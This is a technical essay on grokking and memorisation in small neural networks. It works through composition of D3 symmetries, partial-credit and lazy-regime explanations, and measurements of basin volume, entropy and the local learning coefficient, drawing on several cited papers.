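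The simplest test to help separate these possibilities is to train a new copy of model B with some of the six-element sequences withheld, then test it on those sequences. A full lookup table would get about 17% of them right, or 33% if the network had also learned the flip bit. Any of the algorithms should get nearly all of them right, and so should a mixture with a table of triples. To detect such a mixture, one could withhold every sequence that contains a particular triple, while keeping other sequences that contain the pairs within it. A network that had to look up that triple would fail on the withheld sequences, while one that composed pairs should succeed.

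Probes could then show which algorithm the network had learned. The most useful target is the product of the third and fourth elements alone, because the pairing method computes it and neither the step-by-step method nor the signed sum does. Probes for the signed sum would target the flip bit of everything before each element, and the signed turn numbers. A probe can sometimes compute a simple quantity itself, so each probe needs a comparison, such as with a network that has learned to fit random answers.

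The last test is to swap internal numbers between inputs, as Li and colleagues did. In the six-element example, the middle pair, r2 · s1, gives s0. Suppose a probe finds this result at one position after layer 1. One could replace the numbers at that position alone with those from a run whose middle pair gives r1. If the network uses the stored product, its answer should change from s2 to r2, since s1 · r1 · s1 = r2. If the replacement numbers come from another pair that gives s0, such as r0 · s0, the answer should stay s2. There is no reason to expect this pattern from a lookup table.

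The result would change what Long's third claim means. Testing a model on withheld sequences can reveal a lookup table, but it can't distinguish between the step-by-step, pairing and signed-sum methods, which give the same answer to every six-element sequence. If model B already uses one of the parallel methods, more examples of that length would not favour a switch to the step-by-step algorithm.

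## Why training tends to find the memorising solution first

Gradient descent changes the weights a little at a time, so it finds a solution most easily if partial versions of that solution already lower the loss. A partial lookup table lowers the loss far more than a partial step-by-step algorithm, even though the full algorithm needs only 36 table entries, compared with 46,656 for the full lookup table.

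### Half a table and half a chain

A network can build a lookup table one answer at a time. Each answer it stores lowers the loss on one sequence, regardless of what it does with the others. If it stores half the answers and guesses the rest, it gets 58.3% of all the answers right.

A chain of steps doesn't earn credit in this way. The sequence r1 · s0 · r2 · s1 · s2 · r1 takes five steps, and the correct result of the third step is r1. Suppose a network does every other step correctly but produces a random symmetry at step three. The last two steps then turn each possible result into a different answer:

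| Result of step three | r0 | r1 | r2 | s0 | s1 | s2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Final answer** | s1 | s2 | s0 | r2 | r0 | r1 |

The correct answer, s2, comes up one time in six, which is no better than guessing. Every row and column of the composition table contains each symmetry exactly once, so composing a uniformly random symmetry with any other symmetry gives a uniformly random result. A network that has learned four of the five steps is therefore no more accurate than one that has learned none, if the fifth is still random.

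Now suppose the network does each of the five steps correctly with probability q and otherwise picks a symmetry at random. All five steps are correct with probability q⁵, and in every other case the answer is random:

P(right answer) = q⁵ + (1 − q⁵)/6

If q is one half, the network gets 19.3% right, against 16.7% by chance. Even with perfectly judged probabilities, its loss on the answer would fall only from 1.792 to 1.789. Here is the comparison with a lookup table that is complete to the same degree:

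| Steps done correctly, or answers stored | Accuracy of the chain | Accuracy of the lookup table |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 50% | 19.3% | 58.3% |
| 75% | 36.4% | 79.2% |
| 90% | 65.9% | 91.7% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The benefit of improving one step depends on how good the others are. When every step is at 50%, raising one of them by a percentage point adds about 0.05 points to the accuracy of the answer. When every step is at 90%, the same improvement adds about 0.55 points.

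Once the chain mostly works, each example also helps it more than it helps the full lookup table. A given cell of the 36-entry table is used in about one six-element sequence in eight, while a given entry in the full lookup table applies to only one sequence in 46,656. The signal for the algorithm is therefore very weak at the start and strong near the end. The exact numbers are only illustrative, because real networks don't make uniformly random mistakes.

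Marchetti and colleagues proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer and any finite group, including D3. Each hidden unit responds to every element of the sequence, and its output is a sum of products of these responses. Only the product that includes every element's response correlates with what the network still has to learn, because the others each leave out at least one element. If each of six responses starts at a tenth of its final size, their product starts at a millionth of its final size.

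The resulting loss curve has long flat stretches and sudden drops. The proof assumes tiny starting weights and training on every possible sequence. It therefore explains why learning the rule starts slowly, but it does not compare the rule with memorisation.

### What theory proves about long chains

Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, proved that a related task becomes exponentially harder as the chain grows. The input is a starting object x, which is one of N objects, together with k permutations (rearrangements of the objects), σ₁ to σₖ. The rule also contains k hidden permutations, π₁ to πₖ, which are the same for every example but never appear in the input. The network has to apply the two kinds alternately:

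f(σ, x) = σₖ(πₖ(… σ₂(π₂(σ₁(π₁(x)))) …))

The network therefore has to discover the hidden permutations from the answers. Wang and colleagues compare this to a question about a quarterback who plays in Sunday's football game. The text gives the position and the day, but the network itself has to know that a quarterback plays football.

Their theorem is about statistical query learners. Such a learner chooses a function of the input and the answer, and receives only the function's average over all possible examples, with an error of up to a set tolerance. Gradient descent is similar because each gradient is an average over examples. An average over n examples typically has an error of about 1/√n, so a very small tolerance requires a very large number of examples.

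The theorem assumes that every example has the full length k and that the learner gets only final answers. To predict well, the learner must then make at least N^(ck) queries or use a tolerance no larger than N^(−ck), where c is an unspecified positive constant. By the 1/√n rule, either the running time or the number of examples grows exponentially with k. About Nk examples, up to logarithmic factors, contain enough information to determine the hidden permutations. But many different choices of hidden permutations give almost uncorrelated answers, so the averages give the learner very little sign that it is getting closer to the right ones.

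Training on shorter chains first removes the exponential requirement. Wang and colleagues trained a transformer on chains of length 1, then 2, 4 and so on up to k, and proved that about k⁴N⁶ examples per stage are enough, up to logarithmic factors. Training on all these lengths at once has a similar guarantee. The layers still learn in order, because a later layer gets almost no gradient until the layer before it produces something useful.

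The guarantees apply to a simplified, attention-only transformer. Wang and colleagues fixed some of its weights in advance to suit the solution and trained the rest with a few very large steps. But they also trained a more ordinary transformer on 100,000 examples. It learned chains of length 4 from an equal mix of lengths 1, 2 and 4, and failed when trained on length 4 alone. In the simplified transformer, each layer doubles the length of the composed chain, so even the successful curriculum leads to the pairing method rather than one step per layer.

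*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern for parity, the task of deciding whether a secret selection of bits contains an odd number of 1s. If the selection is a fixed share of the input, a gradient-based learner that sees only final answers does essentially no better than guessing with polynomially many examples and queries. Huang and colleagues proved that their transformer learns the task from a polynomial number of examples when it is first given every intermediate result and these results are then removed level by level.

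These theorems do not apply directly to Long's task:

| | Lower bound of Wang and colleagues | Long's runs |
|---|---|---|
| What the network must discover | k separate hidden permutations | One 36-entry table, the same at every step |
| Possible full-length inputs | More than 10³³ for N = 5 and k = 16 | 46,656 |
| Length of the training examples | Full length only | One to six elements in the weighted mix |
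| Length of the chain | Grows without limit | Fixed |

The first difference matters most, because a lower bound of this kind needs a huge class of possible rules and Long's task has only one. Even a learner that had to work out which symbol stood for which symmetry would have only 720 assignments to test. The comparison with parity is limited in the same way, because parity is hard when the learner doesn't know which bits count, and in Long's task every element counts. Neither bound covers how fast a network memorises, so neither can show that a network will memorise first on a task small enough to memorise.

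The reason short examples help does carry over. If the lengths in Long's weighted mix count elements, a particular two-element sequence comes up about once in 820 examples, and a particular six-element sequence about once in 118,000. The two-element sequences contain the 36-entry table directly. A standard transformer can't simply reuse what it learns from them, though, because each layer has its own weights and would need its own copy of the table. The mix alone was not enough for model B.

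### When an approximate rule comes first

A network may learn an approximate rule early if that rule lowers the loss by itself, so the argument about partial credit does not imply that networks always memorise first.

In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add four numbers between 0 and 999, using a million of the 10¹² possible problems. The networks learned the thousands digit of the answer first and the units last, whereas a person adding on paper starts with the units and carries to the left. They did so even when they had to write the units first, which slowed learning overall. Larger networks learned in the same order, as did a language model with a billion weights that had already been trained on ordinary text.

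This order fits the argument about partial credit, although it looks strange as a procedure. If one of the four numbers has a large first digit, the thousands digit of the sum is more likely to be high, so a rough estimate already earns some credit. Partial information doesn't help with the units digit, just as it doesn't help with the composition of symmetries. If the units digits of three numbers are known and the fourth is random, the units digit of the sum is random too.

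Zhao and colleagues measured how much information each input digit gives about each output digit. The first digits of the inputs gave information about the thousands digit, but single input digits gave none about the lower digits of the answer. Once the carry is known, a single input digit does help predict the lower digits. In the simpler case of adding 7 and an unknown digit, a carry means that the unknown digit is at least 3, so the units digit of the sum is between 0 and 6. A network that has learned something about the carries can therefore start to predict lower digits better than chance.

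To test this, the researchers replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit. The networks then failed to learn the lower digits, and most error rates were still near chance after hundreds of thousands of steps. This is good evidence that the early, approximate skill made the later ones learnable, although they did not look inside the networks to see how.

An approximate rule can also interfere with learning. When Zhao and colleagues trained networks to compare two four-digit numbers, learning to recognise equal numbers temporarily made them worse at comparing the thousands digits. Networks that had learned to sort four numbers sometimes output numbers that mixed digits from two inputs. This happened in 6.6% of cases when two comparisons between digits gave opposite results, and in 3.6% when they agreed. A network can thus settle on something that is neither a lookup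 table nor the full algorithm.

Six-element sequences of symmetries have fewer approximate rules of this kind, because knowing any five elements gives no information about the answer. A network could partly predict the answer by counting flips, but only if it counted them in all six elements. This makes early memorisation more likely in Long's task than in addition, where the table of possible sums is also far too large to store.

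### Fitting the data with features that barely change

A second explanation for early memorisation is based on the network's starting weights. Unlike the partial-credit explanation, which depends on the task, it also applies to tasks without a chain of steps.

A network's features are the quantities it computes internally before combining them into an answer. At first they come from random weights. If the network can fit the training data with only tiny changes to its weights, the features stay almost as they were, and training mainly changes how the network combines them. Researchers call this the lazy regime. For small changes to the starting weights θ₀, the network's output is approximately

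f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradients ∇f(x; θ₀) are fixed for each input, so they act as fixed features, and the network behaves like a linear model that learns a weight for each one. In the rich regime, by contrast, the features change substantially.

Large starting weights favour the lazy regime. Suppose the output is the product of two weights and has to rise by 1. If both weights start at 10, an increase of about 0.5% in each is enough. If both start at 0.1, each has to grow to about ten times its size.

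With enough fixed features, a linear model can fit almost any set of answers, but it generalises only if inputs with the same answer have similar features. Random features usually don't meet this condition for modular addition. For example, 3 + 4 and 3 + 5 share a symbol but have different answers, while 3 + 4 and 2 + 5 have the same answer but share no symbol.

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, proposed that grokking happens when a network first fits the data with its initial features and only later learns better ones. They named three conditions for a delay:

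1. The patterns that the initial features fit most easily do not match the correct answers.
2. There are enough training examples for the network to generalise eventually, but not so many that training and test loss fall together.
3. The network starts in the lazy regime.

They also presented evidence that moving networks between the regimes can control grokking in one-layer transformers and in classifiers of handwritten digits.

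*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) proved that a similar switch occurs in several settings with large starting weights and small weight decay. An implicit bias is the training method's tendency to reach one kind of solution among the many that fit the training data. Early in training, the bias leads to solutions that overfit, and later a different bias corrects this. According to the paper, large starting weights and small weight decay may not be the only cause of the switch.

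In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025), the network quickly reaches the lazy solution, then drifts slowly through weight settings that also fit the data until it approaches the rich solution. Weight decay can trigger or speed up this drift. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) follows the gradient that reaches the hidden layer of a two-layer network for modular addition. At first, noise and the peculiarities of individual examples dominate this gradient. Later it develops a component that matches the task and changes the features in a consistent direction.

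Fitting the data too quickly can delay this change. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) points out that once the output layer fits the labels, little error remains to drive changes in the hidden layer. A large learning rate early in training can prevent this by slowing the overfitting. The paper also lists three situations in which no grokking appears: the network stays in the lazy regime, it learns useful features so early that there is no delay, or it learns features that do not generalise because the data are too few or too noisy. Model B could be in any of these situations, and Long's results do not show which.

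If large starting weights cause the delay, smaller ones should remove it. *Position* (2025) describes grokking as a special case of poor initialisation and lists remedies such as shrinking the starting weights, shrinking the network's output or enlarging the target values. It cites experiments by Kumar and colleagues in which such changes removed the delay in various settings. These experiments are stronger evidence of a causal link than the observation that weight size and grokking often change together. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) concludes that cause and effect in that correlation are still unclear.

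Delayed generalisation can also occur without a move from lazy to rich training. Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, produced a delay in a model that has no features to learn. The model separates two classes with a flat boundary, w · x + b = 0, and the correct boundary has b = 0. At first, all the training examples influence b. As w grows, the model becomes confident about most of them, and soon only those closest to the boundary still influence b.

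If one class has more of these close examples, they push b away from zero, and accuracy on new examples falls while accuracy on the training examples stays high. The error on new examples fades as w grows relative to b. But w grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so its value at step one thousand doubles only at about step one million. This delay requires neither weight decay nor large starting weights. A delayed rise in accuracy on new examples is therefore weak evidence for the lazy-to-rich account unless someone has also measured the features.

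Nobody has reported such a measurement for Long's networks. By a simple count, model B could have fitted its data in the lazy regime, since the full table has about 280,000 output values (six for each of 46,656 sequences) and the network has roughly 900,000 weights. If the lazy regime is the main obstacle, smaller starting weights should help even with the same examples, but if the main obstacle is weak partial credit, they should help much less than changing the examples would.

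### Why scoring every token might matter

Neither explanation accounts for the difference between Long's two kinds of training. Answer-only and full-sequence loss give the same signal about the answer, and the answer depends on the same chain in both cases. Yet some standard networks learned at least part of the sequential algorithm under answer-only loss, while none did under full-sequence loss. Two hypotheses might explain this, though both are untested in Long's setting.

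One hypothesis is that the random tokens add too much noise. In the format that *training a transformer to compose one step per layer* describes, the network makes thirteen predictions for a six-element sequence. Six are of random elements, six are of operators or the token that prompts the answer, and one is of the answer. Once the network gives each possible element a probability of one sixth, the gradients from predicting the random elements average out to zero. But a single batch will contain slightly more of some elements than others, so it still pushes the weights in arbitrary directions.

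This noise could drown out the weak signal from a half-working chain more easily than the stronger signal from a lookup table. Adam could make this worse because it takes smaller steps for weights whose gradients fluctuate a lot.

Zhao and colleagues provide some evidence against noise as a general explanation. Their networks failed to learn the lower digits when the thousands digit was randomised. They then restored the correct digits but left the thousands digit out of the loss. This removed the noise, yet accuracy on the lower digits stayed near chance. The networks had failed because they lacked the useful signal from the thousands digit. Long's random elements never carried a useful signal, so noise could still matter more in his task.

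The other hypothesis is that full-sequence loss interferes with the positions where the network would store its intermediate states. Long found these states at the operator tokens, where full-sequence loss also requires the network to predict the next element, which is random and unrelated to the intermediate state.

If an intermediate state reaches the output at one of these positions and gets a probability of 90%, with the other five symmetries sharing the rest, the average loss on the next element is about 3.28 instead of 1.79. A six-element sequence has four such positions, so the total loss rises by about 5.9, while a perfect answer lowers it by only 1.79. Early in training, gradient descent might therefore remove the intermediate states before later layers have learned to use them.

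A network can avoid this conflict by storing an intermediate state in a form that doesn't affect its output, or by erasing it in a later layer. Model A kept its algorithm under full-sequence loss, so if this hypothesis is right, that loss only makes the algorithm hard to find.

An experiment could help separate the hypotheses by replacing each random element, only as a target, with a fixed probability of one sixth for every symmetry. This would remove the noise from random targets but keep the average gradient the same, and the network would still have to give uninformative outputs at the operator tokens. If networks then learned the sequential algorithm, noise would be the likelier cause. Leaving the random elements out of the loss would not separate the hypotheses, because it would remove both the noise and the conflict.

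The opposite experiment would keep the noise and give the network somewhere else to store its results, for example by adding a blank token after each element and not scoring the prediction made there. If the network then succeeded, that would suggest the conflict over positions was the obstacle.

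## Measuring basins: volume, flatness and barriers

The slope of the loss landscape near the starting weights gives only a weak early signal for a step-by-step algorithm. Long suspects that the landscape makes memorisation easier, and the size of the regions that solutions occupy could also be a reason. If memorising solutions take up much more of the weight space than algorithmic ones, training is more likely to reach one of them. Two groups that measured this for modular arithmetic got results that seem to contradict each other.

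### Why size might matter

The volume hypothesis is that training tends to find the kind of solution that takes up the most volume in weight space. Volume here means the size of the region where the training loss stays below a chosen threshold. Weights picked at random land in a region with a probability proportional to its volume. The related flat minima hypothesis is that flatter solutions generalise better. Flat solutions have large volumes, so if both hypotheses are true, training should usually find solutions that generalise.

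In many dimensions, small differences in flatness produce enormous differences in volume. Fan and colleagues point out that a minimum twice as flat in each of N directions has 2ᴺ times the volume. For a network of 400,000 weights, 1% more width in every direction multiplies the volume by about 10¹⁷²⁸.

There is some evidence for the volume hypothesis in image classifiers. Fan and colleagues cite experiments on small versions of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, in which randomly guessed weights that fit the training data generalised about as well as weights found by gradient descent. They also trained networks on a dataset plus some wrongly labelled examples. These networks still fit the original examples but did worse on new ones, and they typically had much smaller volumes than normally trained networks. The difference was noticeable even when the wrongly labelled examples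 amounted to about 3% of the original training set.

However, gradient descent doesn't pick weights at random. A small low-loss region can have a large basin if many starting points lead to it, just as a small lake can collect water from a large area of land. The measurements below are of the low-loss region, not its basin, although papers often call the result "basin volume".

### The region around one solution

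To estimate the volume around a trained network, Fan and colleagues chose a random direction in weight space and moved the weights that way until the training loss passed a threshold. They recorded the distance r and repeated this for 500 directions. In n dimensions, the volume is

V = V_ball × average of rⁿ

where V_ball is the volume of a ball of radius 1. The threshold was 0.1 for most tasks and 0.01 for modular arithmetic, where the losses are much smaller. They corrected for the sizes of the weights with the rescaling that Li and colleagues had proposed.

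This method finds only points that can be reached in a straight line, so it misses most of a curved valley. The result also depends almost entirely on the longest of the 500 distances. With 400,000 weights, if 499 distances are 1 and one is 1.01, the longest contributes about 10¹⁷²⁸ to the sum and the others together contribute 499. A narrow region can therefore look large because one random direction happened to be unusually flat.

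Fan and colleagues argue that the differences between their networks were too large for such errors to matter, and they saw the same trends with only 50 directions. Their argument is convincing for images but less so for modular arithmetic, where the volumes varied about as much between random seeds as between dataset sizes.

Their grokking experiment used a network with one hidden layer, trained on about a third of the examples for arithmetic modulo 97. Between 500 and 5,000 epochs (passes through the training set), the training loss barely changed while test accuracy rose sharply. The volume shrank steadily, starting before test accuracy began to rise. The same thing happened in networks trained on 31% and 30% of the data, which took longer to generalise. Extra training on MNIST hardly changed the volume or the accuracy.

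Fan and colleagues saw the volume around the network fall gradually, whereas a popular explanation of grokking predicts that it will rise when the network generalises. *How to explain grokking* (2024) proposes that the set of weights with zero training loss contains narrow ravines and wide valleys, and that the algorithmic solution most likely lies in a wide valley. A network that wanders at random among these weights would then end up in a wide valley because there is more room there.

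Their result partly supports Long's suspicion, because the larger, memorising region should be easier to find. It doesn't explain why training would then leave a large region for a smaller one. One possible explanation is pressure towards smaller weights, which the next section discusses.

### All the solutions at a given loss

Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, measured the whole weight space instead of the surroundings of one network. They used a one-layer transformer and three operations modulo 67: x + y, x² + y and x³ + xy² + y. Half of each table was for training. The network grokked the first two operations and never learned the third. For each task, they estimated the entropy

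S(L, A) = ln V(L, A)

where V(L, A) is the volume of all the weight settings that have training loss L and test accuracy A. Only differences in entropy matter here. If one combination has an entropy 100 higher than another, it takes up e¹⁰⁰ times as much space.

The researchers measured this with Wang–Landau sampling, because almost no weights picked at random would fit the data. The method moves the weights around while keeping a running estimate of the entropy. Each time the network visits a combination of loss and accuracy, the program raises the estimate there, which pushes the network towards combinations it has visited less. Once the visits are evenly spread, the estimate shows how much space each combination takes up. This took between 20 and 80 million updates per task. The sampler is a measuring tool rather than a training method, because it steers by test accuracy and so needs the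 answers to the test examples.

For the tasks that grokked, generalising solutions took up far more space than memorising ones. Ordinary training followed a path with entropy well below the maximum possible at the same training loss.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for an entropy barrier, a bottleneck where very few weight settings have an intermediate test accuracy, but found none. Such a barrier could slow training even where the loss is flat, because training could take a long time to reach one of those few settings.

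"Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?" compares grokking to the behaviour of glass. When a liquid cools quickly, its atoms can get stuck in a disordered arrangement and then creep towards a more stable one. The training loss corresponds to the energy, memorisation to the rapid cooling and grokking to the slow creep.

Earlier work on two-layer networks learning to imitate another network described grokking as a first-order phase transition, like water freezing, in which the network has to cross a barrier between two states. In that work, memorisation and generalisation were at separate minima of a quantity that combines loss and volume. Zhang and colleagues reject this account for their transformer, but their measurements can't rule it out for the networks in the earlier work.

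The map also has only two coordinates, training loss and test accuracy. Two networks with the same training loss and a test accuracy of 50% share a point on it, even if they are far apart in weight space and no low-loss path joins them. So the map shows that intermediate solutions are plentiful, but not that a memorising network can reach them.

The result also depends on the range of weights included. To keep the volumes finite, the researchers confined the weights in each layer to a range wide enough for normal training. These limits define a box with many dimensions, and most of its volume belongs to networks with large weights. If each weight can be anywhere between −1 and 1, its typical size is about 0.58, whereas a trained network whose largest weights are near 1 will usually have many that are much smaller. The totals therefore mostly describe networks with larger weights than ordinary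 training produces.

When Zhang and colleagues instead fixed the overall size of the weights at a value that prevents grokking, the gap between the training path and the highest available entropy became much smaller but did not disappear. They take this as a sign that a network that doesn't grok is never far from equilibrium. The smaller gap also means that a comparison of volumes can depend heavily on which part of weight space it covers.

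### Whether the two results conflict

The two groups measured different things:

| | Fan and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as volume | The region within a straight line of one trained network | All weight settings, within limits, with a given training loss and test accuracy |
| Network | One hidden layer | One-layer transformer |
| Task | Arithmetic modulo 97 | Three operations modulo 67 |
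| Result | The volume shrinks as the network generalises | Generalising solutions take up far more space in total |

Both results can be true if generalising solutions are smaller but more numerous. For example, ten memorising regions with a volume of 1,000 each add up to 10,000, while a million generalising regions with a volume of 1 each add up to 1,000,000. Fan and colleagues found that training on modular arithmetic sometimes reached solutions with smaller volumes than others that also fit the data, and they suggest that there may be a great many of these small solutions.

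Neither group counted the regions, so this is only a possible explanation. Counting them may not make sense, because low-loss solutions are often connected. A single long, curved valley could have a huge total volume but would look small from any point inside it when measured only along straight lines.

In the only direct measurement of the totals, memorising solutions for modular arithmetic fill the smaller share of the low-loss space. This evidence doesn't support the simplest version of Long's suspicion, that they fill most of it. It seems more likely that memorising solutions are easier to reach from where training starts, which would fit the lazy regime.

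### How training can be slow without a barrier

Some older evidence supports the idea that a network must get past an obstacle to grok. Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, trained two-layer transformers on modular addition and plotted the loss along straight lines from the weights at various times to the weights after grokking. The training loss had two low points, but the loss on held-out examples was low at only one of them. They concluded that a rough valley of bad solutions separates memorisation from generalisation. They also warned against reading too much into such low-dimensional plots, and a network can often go around a bump on a straight line.

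Their measurements of curvature suggest a simpler reason for the delay. The largest curvature was high and the smallest was usually close to zero, as in a valley with steep sides and a nearly level floor. If the curvature is 100 across such a valley and 0.001 along it, gradient descent becomes unstable at learning rates above 0.02, because each step across the valley overshoots the bottom by more than the last. But at 0.02, the network needs about 35,000 steps to halve its distance from the minimum along the floor. These figures are for plain gradient descent, and Adam would change them.

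Notsawo and colleagues also noticed brief disturbances in which the loss rose and fell again and the smallest curvature became negative. The training loss tended to oscillate during the first 400 steps at the same settings of learning rate and weight decay at which networks generalised within 10,000 steps. Checking for these early oscillations could save computing time when searching for settings that lead to grokking, but the correlation does not establish that the oscillations cause grokking.

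Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, followed up the work on glass by measuring how the weights move. They trained the one-layer transformer on x² + y modulo 67, with 20 runs of 10,000 epochs, and used three measures:

| Measure | How it works | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility | How far the weights move in 20 epochs | Fell from about 1 to 0.01 in the first 100 epochs, and to about 0.0001 by the end |
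| Replica correlation | Copy a network, add slightly different noise to each copy, and check how similar their weights remain | Copies made after 100 or 1,000 epochs stayed almost identical for a long time; copies made at the start drifted apart |
| Fractal dimension | Compare the length of the path with the distance between its ends: 1 for a straight path, 2 for a random walk | Fell to about 1 when training accuracy reached 99% |

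As Chan and colleagues acknowledge, low mobility alone is weak evidence for the comparison with glass, because a network can move slowly for other reasons, such as a falling learning rate. The dependence on age is more distinctive of glass, which also responds less to a disturbance the longer it has been settling.

They then tried to dislodge the network by swapping the values of randomly chosen pairs of weights in a layer whenever that layer's path became nearly straight. The number of pairs was equal to 1% of the layer's weights. The network generalised after about 650 epochs, compared with about 3,000 for a network trained with weight decay and no swaps. Adding a large amount of random noise to the weights had a similar effect.

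Swapping two values leaves the overall size of the weights the same, and these runs had no weight decay, so the swaps did not work by shrinking the weights. They may have worked by erasing what the network had memorised. The program rejected a swap only if it raised the training loss above its value before any training, so a swap could wipe out most of the stored answers and still be accepted. The experiment is good evidence that leaving the memorising solution speeds up grokking, but weaker evidence that the network generalises because it drifts towards a larger volume. It also covers only one task, and the fractal dimension depends on the 20-epoch window.

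Weight decay could even pull a network towards a smaller volume. Luo, Gagné and colleagues (2026), in *A Stochastic-Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking*, propose that the starting weights lie on a thin outer shell, the memorising solutions on a shell inside it and the generalising solutions in a compact core. In 400,000 dimensions, shrinking a ball's radius by 1% leaves about 10⁻¹⁷⁴⁶ of its volume. However, the theory covers only solutions that Adam can reach with a penalty on large weights, and it does not give the fraction of the memorising shell or the core that fits the data.

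If such a penalty is counted as part of the loss, a memorising solution may not be at a minimum. A gentle slope may lead all the way out of it, and the network would then look stuck only because the slope is so slight. Kaarel and Dmitry discuss this possibility in *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, a dialogue on LessWrong.

### The local learning coefficient

The volume around a solution depends on the loss threshold, which is an arbitrary choice. The local learning coefficient describes how the volume changes as the threshold gets smaller. Let V(ε) be the volume of the nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's own loss. For small ε,

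V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

up to logarithmic factors, where c is a constant and λ is the local learning coefficient. If λ is low, the volume shrinks slowly as one demands a lower loss. Here are three examples with two weights, a and b:

| Loss | Shape near a = b = 0 | Low-loss area | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | A bowl | Proportional to ε | 1 |
| a² | A straight valley | Proportional to √ε | ½ |
| a²b² | Two valleys that cross | Roughly √ε · ln(1/ε) | ½ |

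Reducing ε by a factor of 100 shrinks the bowl's low-loss area by a factor of 100, but the straight valley's by only a factor of 10. The third loss comes from a tiny two-layer network whose output, a × b, should be zero. It is the simplest case with a logarithmic factor.

In an ordinary bowl, each weight adds ½ to λ, so 2λ is like a count of the weights that matter. Multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten does not change λ, though it does change most measures of sharpness.

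A solution with a lower λ doesn't always have the larger volume. Suppose the volume is 1,000ε² around a memorising solution and ε around a generalising one. At ε = 0.01, the memorising solution has ten times the volume. At 0.001 they are equal, and at 0.0001 the generalising solution has ten times the volume. In principle, a network could move to a solution with a lower λ but a smaller volume at the threshold Fan and colleagues used. But they saw the same trends when they repeated their comparison of dataset sizes on modular arithmetic with a threshold of 0.001, so there is no sign of such a reversal down to that level.

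The coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a statistical theory about models in which many weight settings do the same thing. After n training examples, the theory gives each weight setting a probability proportional to e^(−n × loss), multiplied by whatever probability it had before the data. Around a solution with average loss L, only settings whose loss is within about 1/n of L contribute much. The whole region therefore gets a probability of roughly e^(−nL) × V(1/n), which is proportional to e^(−nL) · n^(−λ). Minus the logarithm of this is the free energy:

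F ≈ nL + λ ln n

The region with the lower free energy is more probable. Imagine an exact solution with L = 0 and λ = 100, and a rough one with L = 0.1 and λ = 40:

| Examples (n) | Free energy of the exact solution | Free energy of the rough solution | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 460.5 | 194.2 | Rough |
| 1,000 | 690.8 | 376.3 | Rough |
| 10,000 | 921.0 | 1,368.4 | Exact |

The switch from the rough solution to the exact one comes at about 5,100 examples. The penalty for the rough solution's errors grows in proportion to the number of examples, n, while the penalty for the exact solution's higher λ grows only in proportion to the logarithm of n.

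In grokking, the number of examples stays the same and both solutions fit them almost perfectly, so λ determines which is more probable. If both losses were zero and the coefficients were still 100 and 40, then with 1,000 examples the solution with the lower λ would be about 10¹⁸⁰ times as probable. A network can still spend most of its training in the less probable solution. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, by Cullen and colleagues, stresses that λ ranks the solutions, but the training method determines when, or whether, the network moves from one to the other. Noisy gradient descent sometimes behaves like random sampling from the theory's probabilities, but no full theory connects the two yet.

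### The coefficient in a network that groks

Cullen and colleagues derived formulas for λ in a two-layer network that learns addition modulo p and has K hidden units, each of which squares its input. For a memorising solution in the lazy regime, where only the output layer learns, λ lies between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2. For a generalising solution that makes full use of the hidden units, λ is K(3p − 1)/2.

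The paper's main experiment used p = 53 and K = 1,024. For these values, the formulas give a coefficient between 2,782.5 and 27,136 for the memorising solution and 80,896 for the generalising one. The generalising solution therefore has the higher coefficient, although the paper explains grokking as a move to a lower one. But the two formulas are not really comparable, because the memorisation formula treats the hidden weights as frozen and doesn't count them.

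Cullen and colleagues allow that a generalising solution may effectively use fewer distinct hidden units, in which case the smaller number replaces K. The coefficient would fall below the top of the memorising range only if the network used at most 343 of its 1,024 units, and below the bottom only if it used at most 35. But in the experiments, the final coefficient grew in proportion to K, so they conclude that a wide network does not simply learn the small network's solution and leave the other units redundant.

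The case for a falling coefficient therefore rests on their measurements. Over 100 random seeds, the estimated λ rose to a peak and then fell, while training accuracy hardly changed and held-out accuracy rose sharply. They computed λ from the training examples alone, yet its curve closely resembled the held-out loss curve. So the network's surroundings in weight space change during grokking, even when the training loss shows almost no sign of it. But the definition of λ assumes that the network is at a minimum, so estimates from the middle of training are harder to interpret. The evidence is also correlational, since nobody in this experiment changed λ to see whether generalisation would follow.

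### Whether grokking needs a flat minimum

Cullen and colleagues also tracked the total curvature of the loss across all directions. It peaked before the network generalised and fell together with λ during the switch. Afterwards it began to rise again while λ continued to fall towards a plateau. This can happen when fewer directions affect the loss but those that still do are more sharply curved. For example, if the curvatures in three directions change from 1, 1 and 1 to 0, 0 and 5, and the first two directions are now completely flat, the total rises from 3 to 5 while λ falls from 1½ to ½.

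The fall in curvature during the switch doesn't quite match the steady decline in volume that Fan and colleagues observed. In a space with very many dimensions, the total curvature roughly determines how far one can move in a random direction before the loss rises by a given amount, at least where the loss is shaped like a bowl. The volume should therefore have risen as the curvature fell. The loss may stop being bowl-shaped before it reaches the threshold of 0.01, or the difference may be due to the rescaling or the training settings. Someone would need to apply both measures to the same network to find out.

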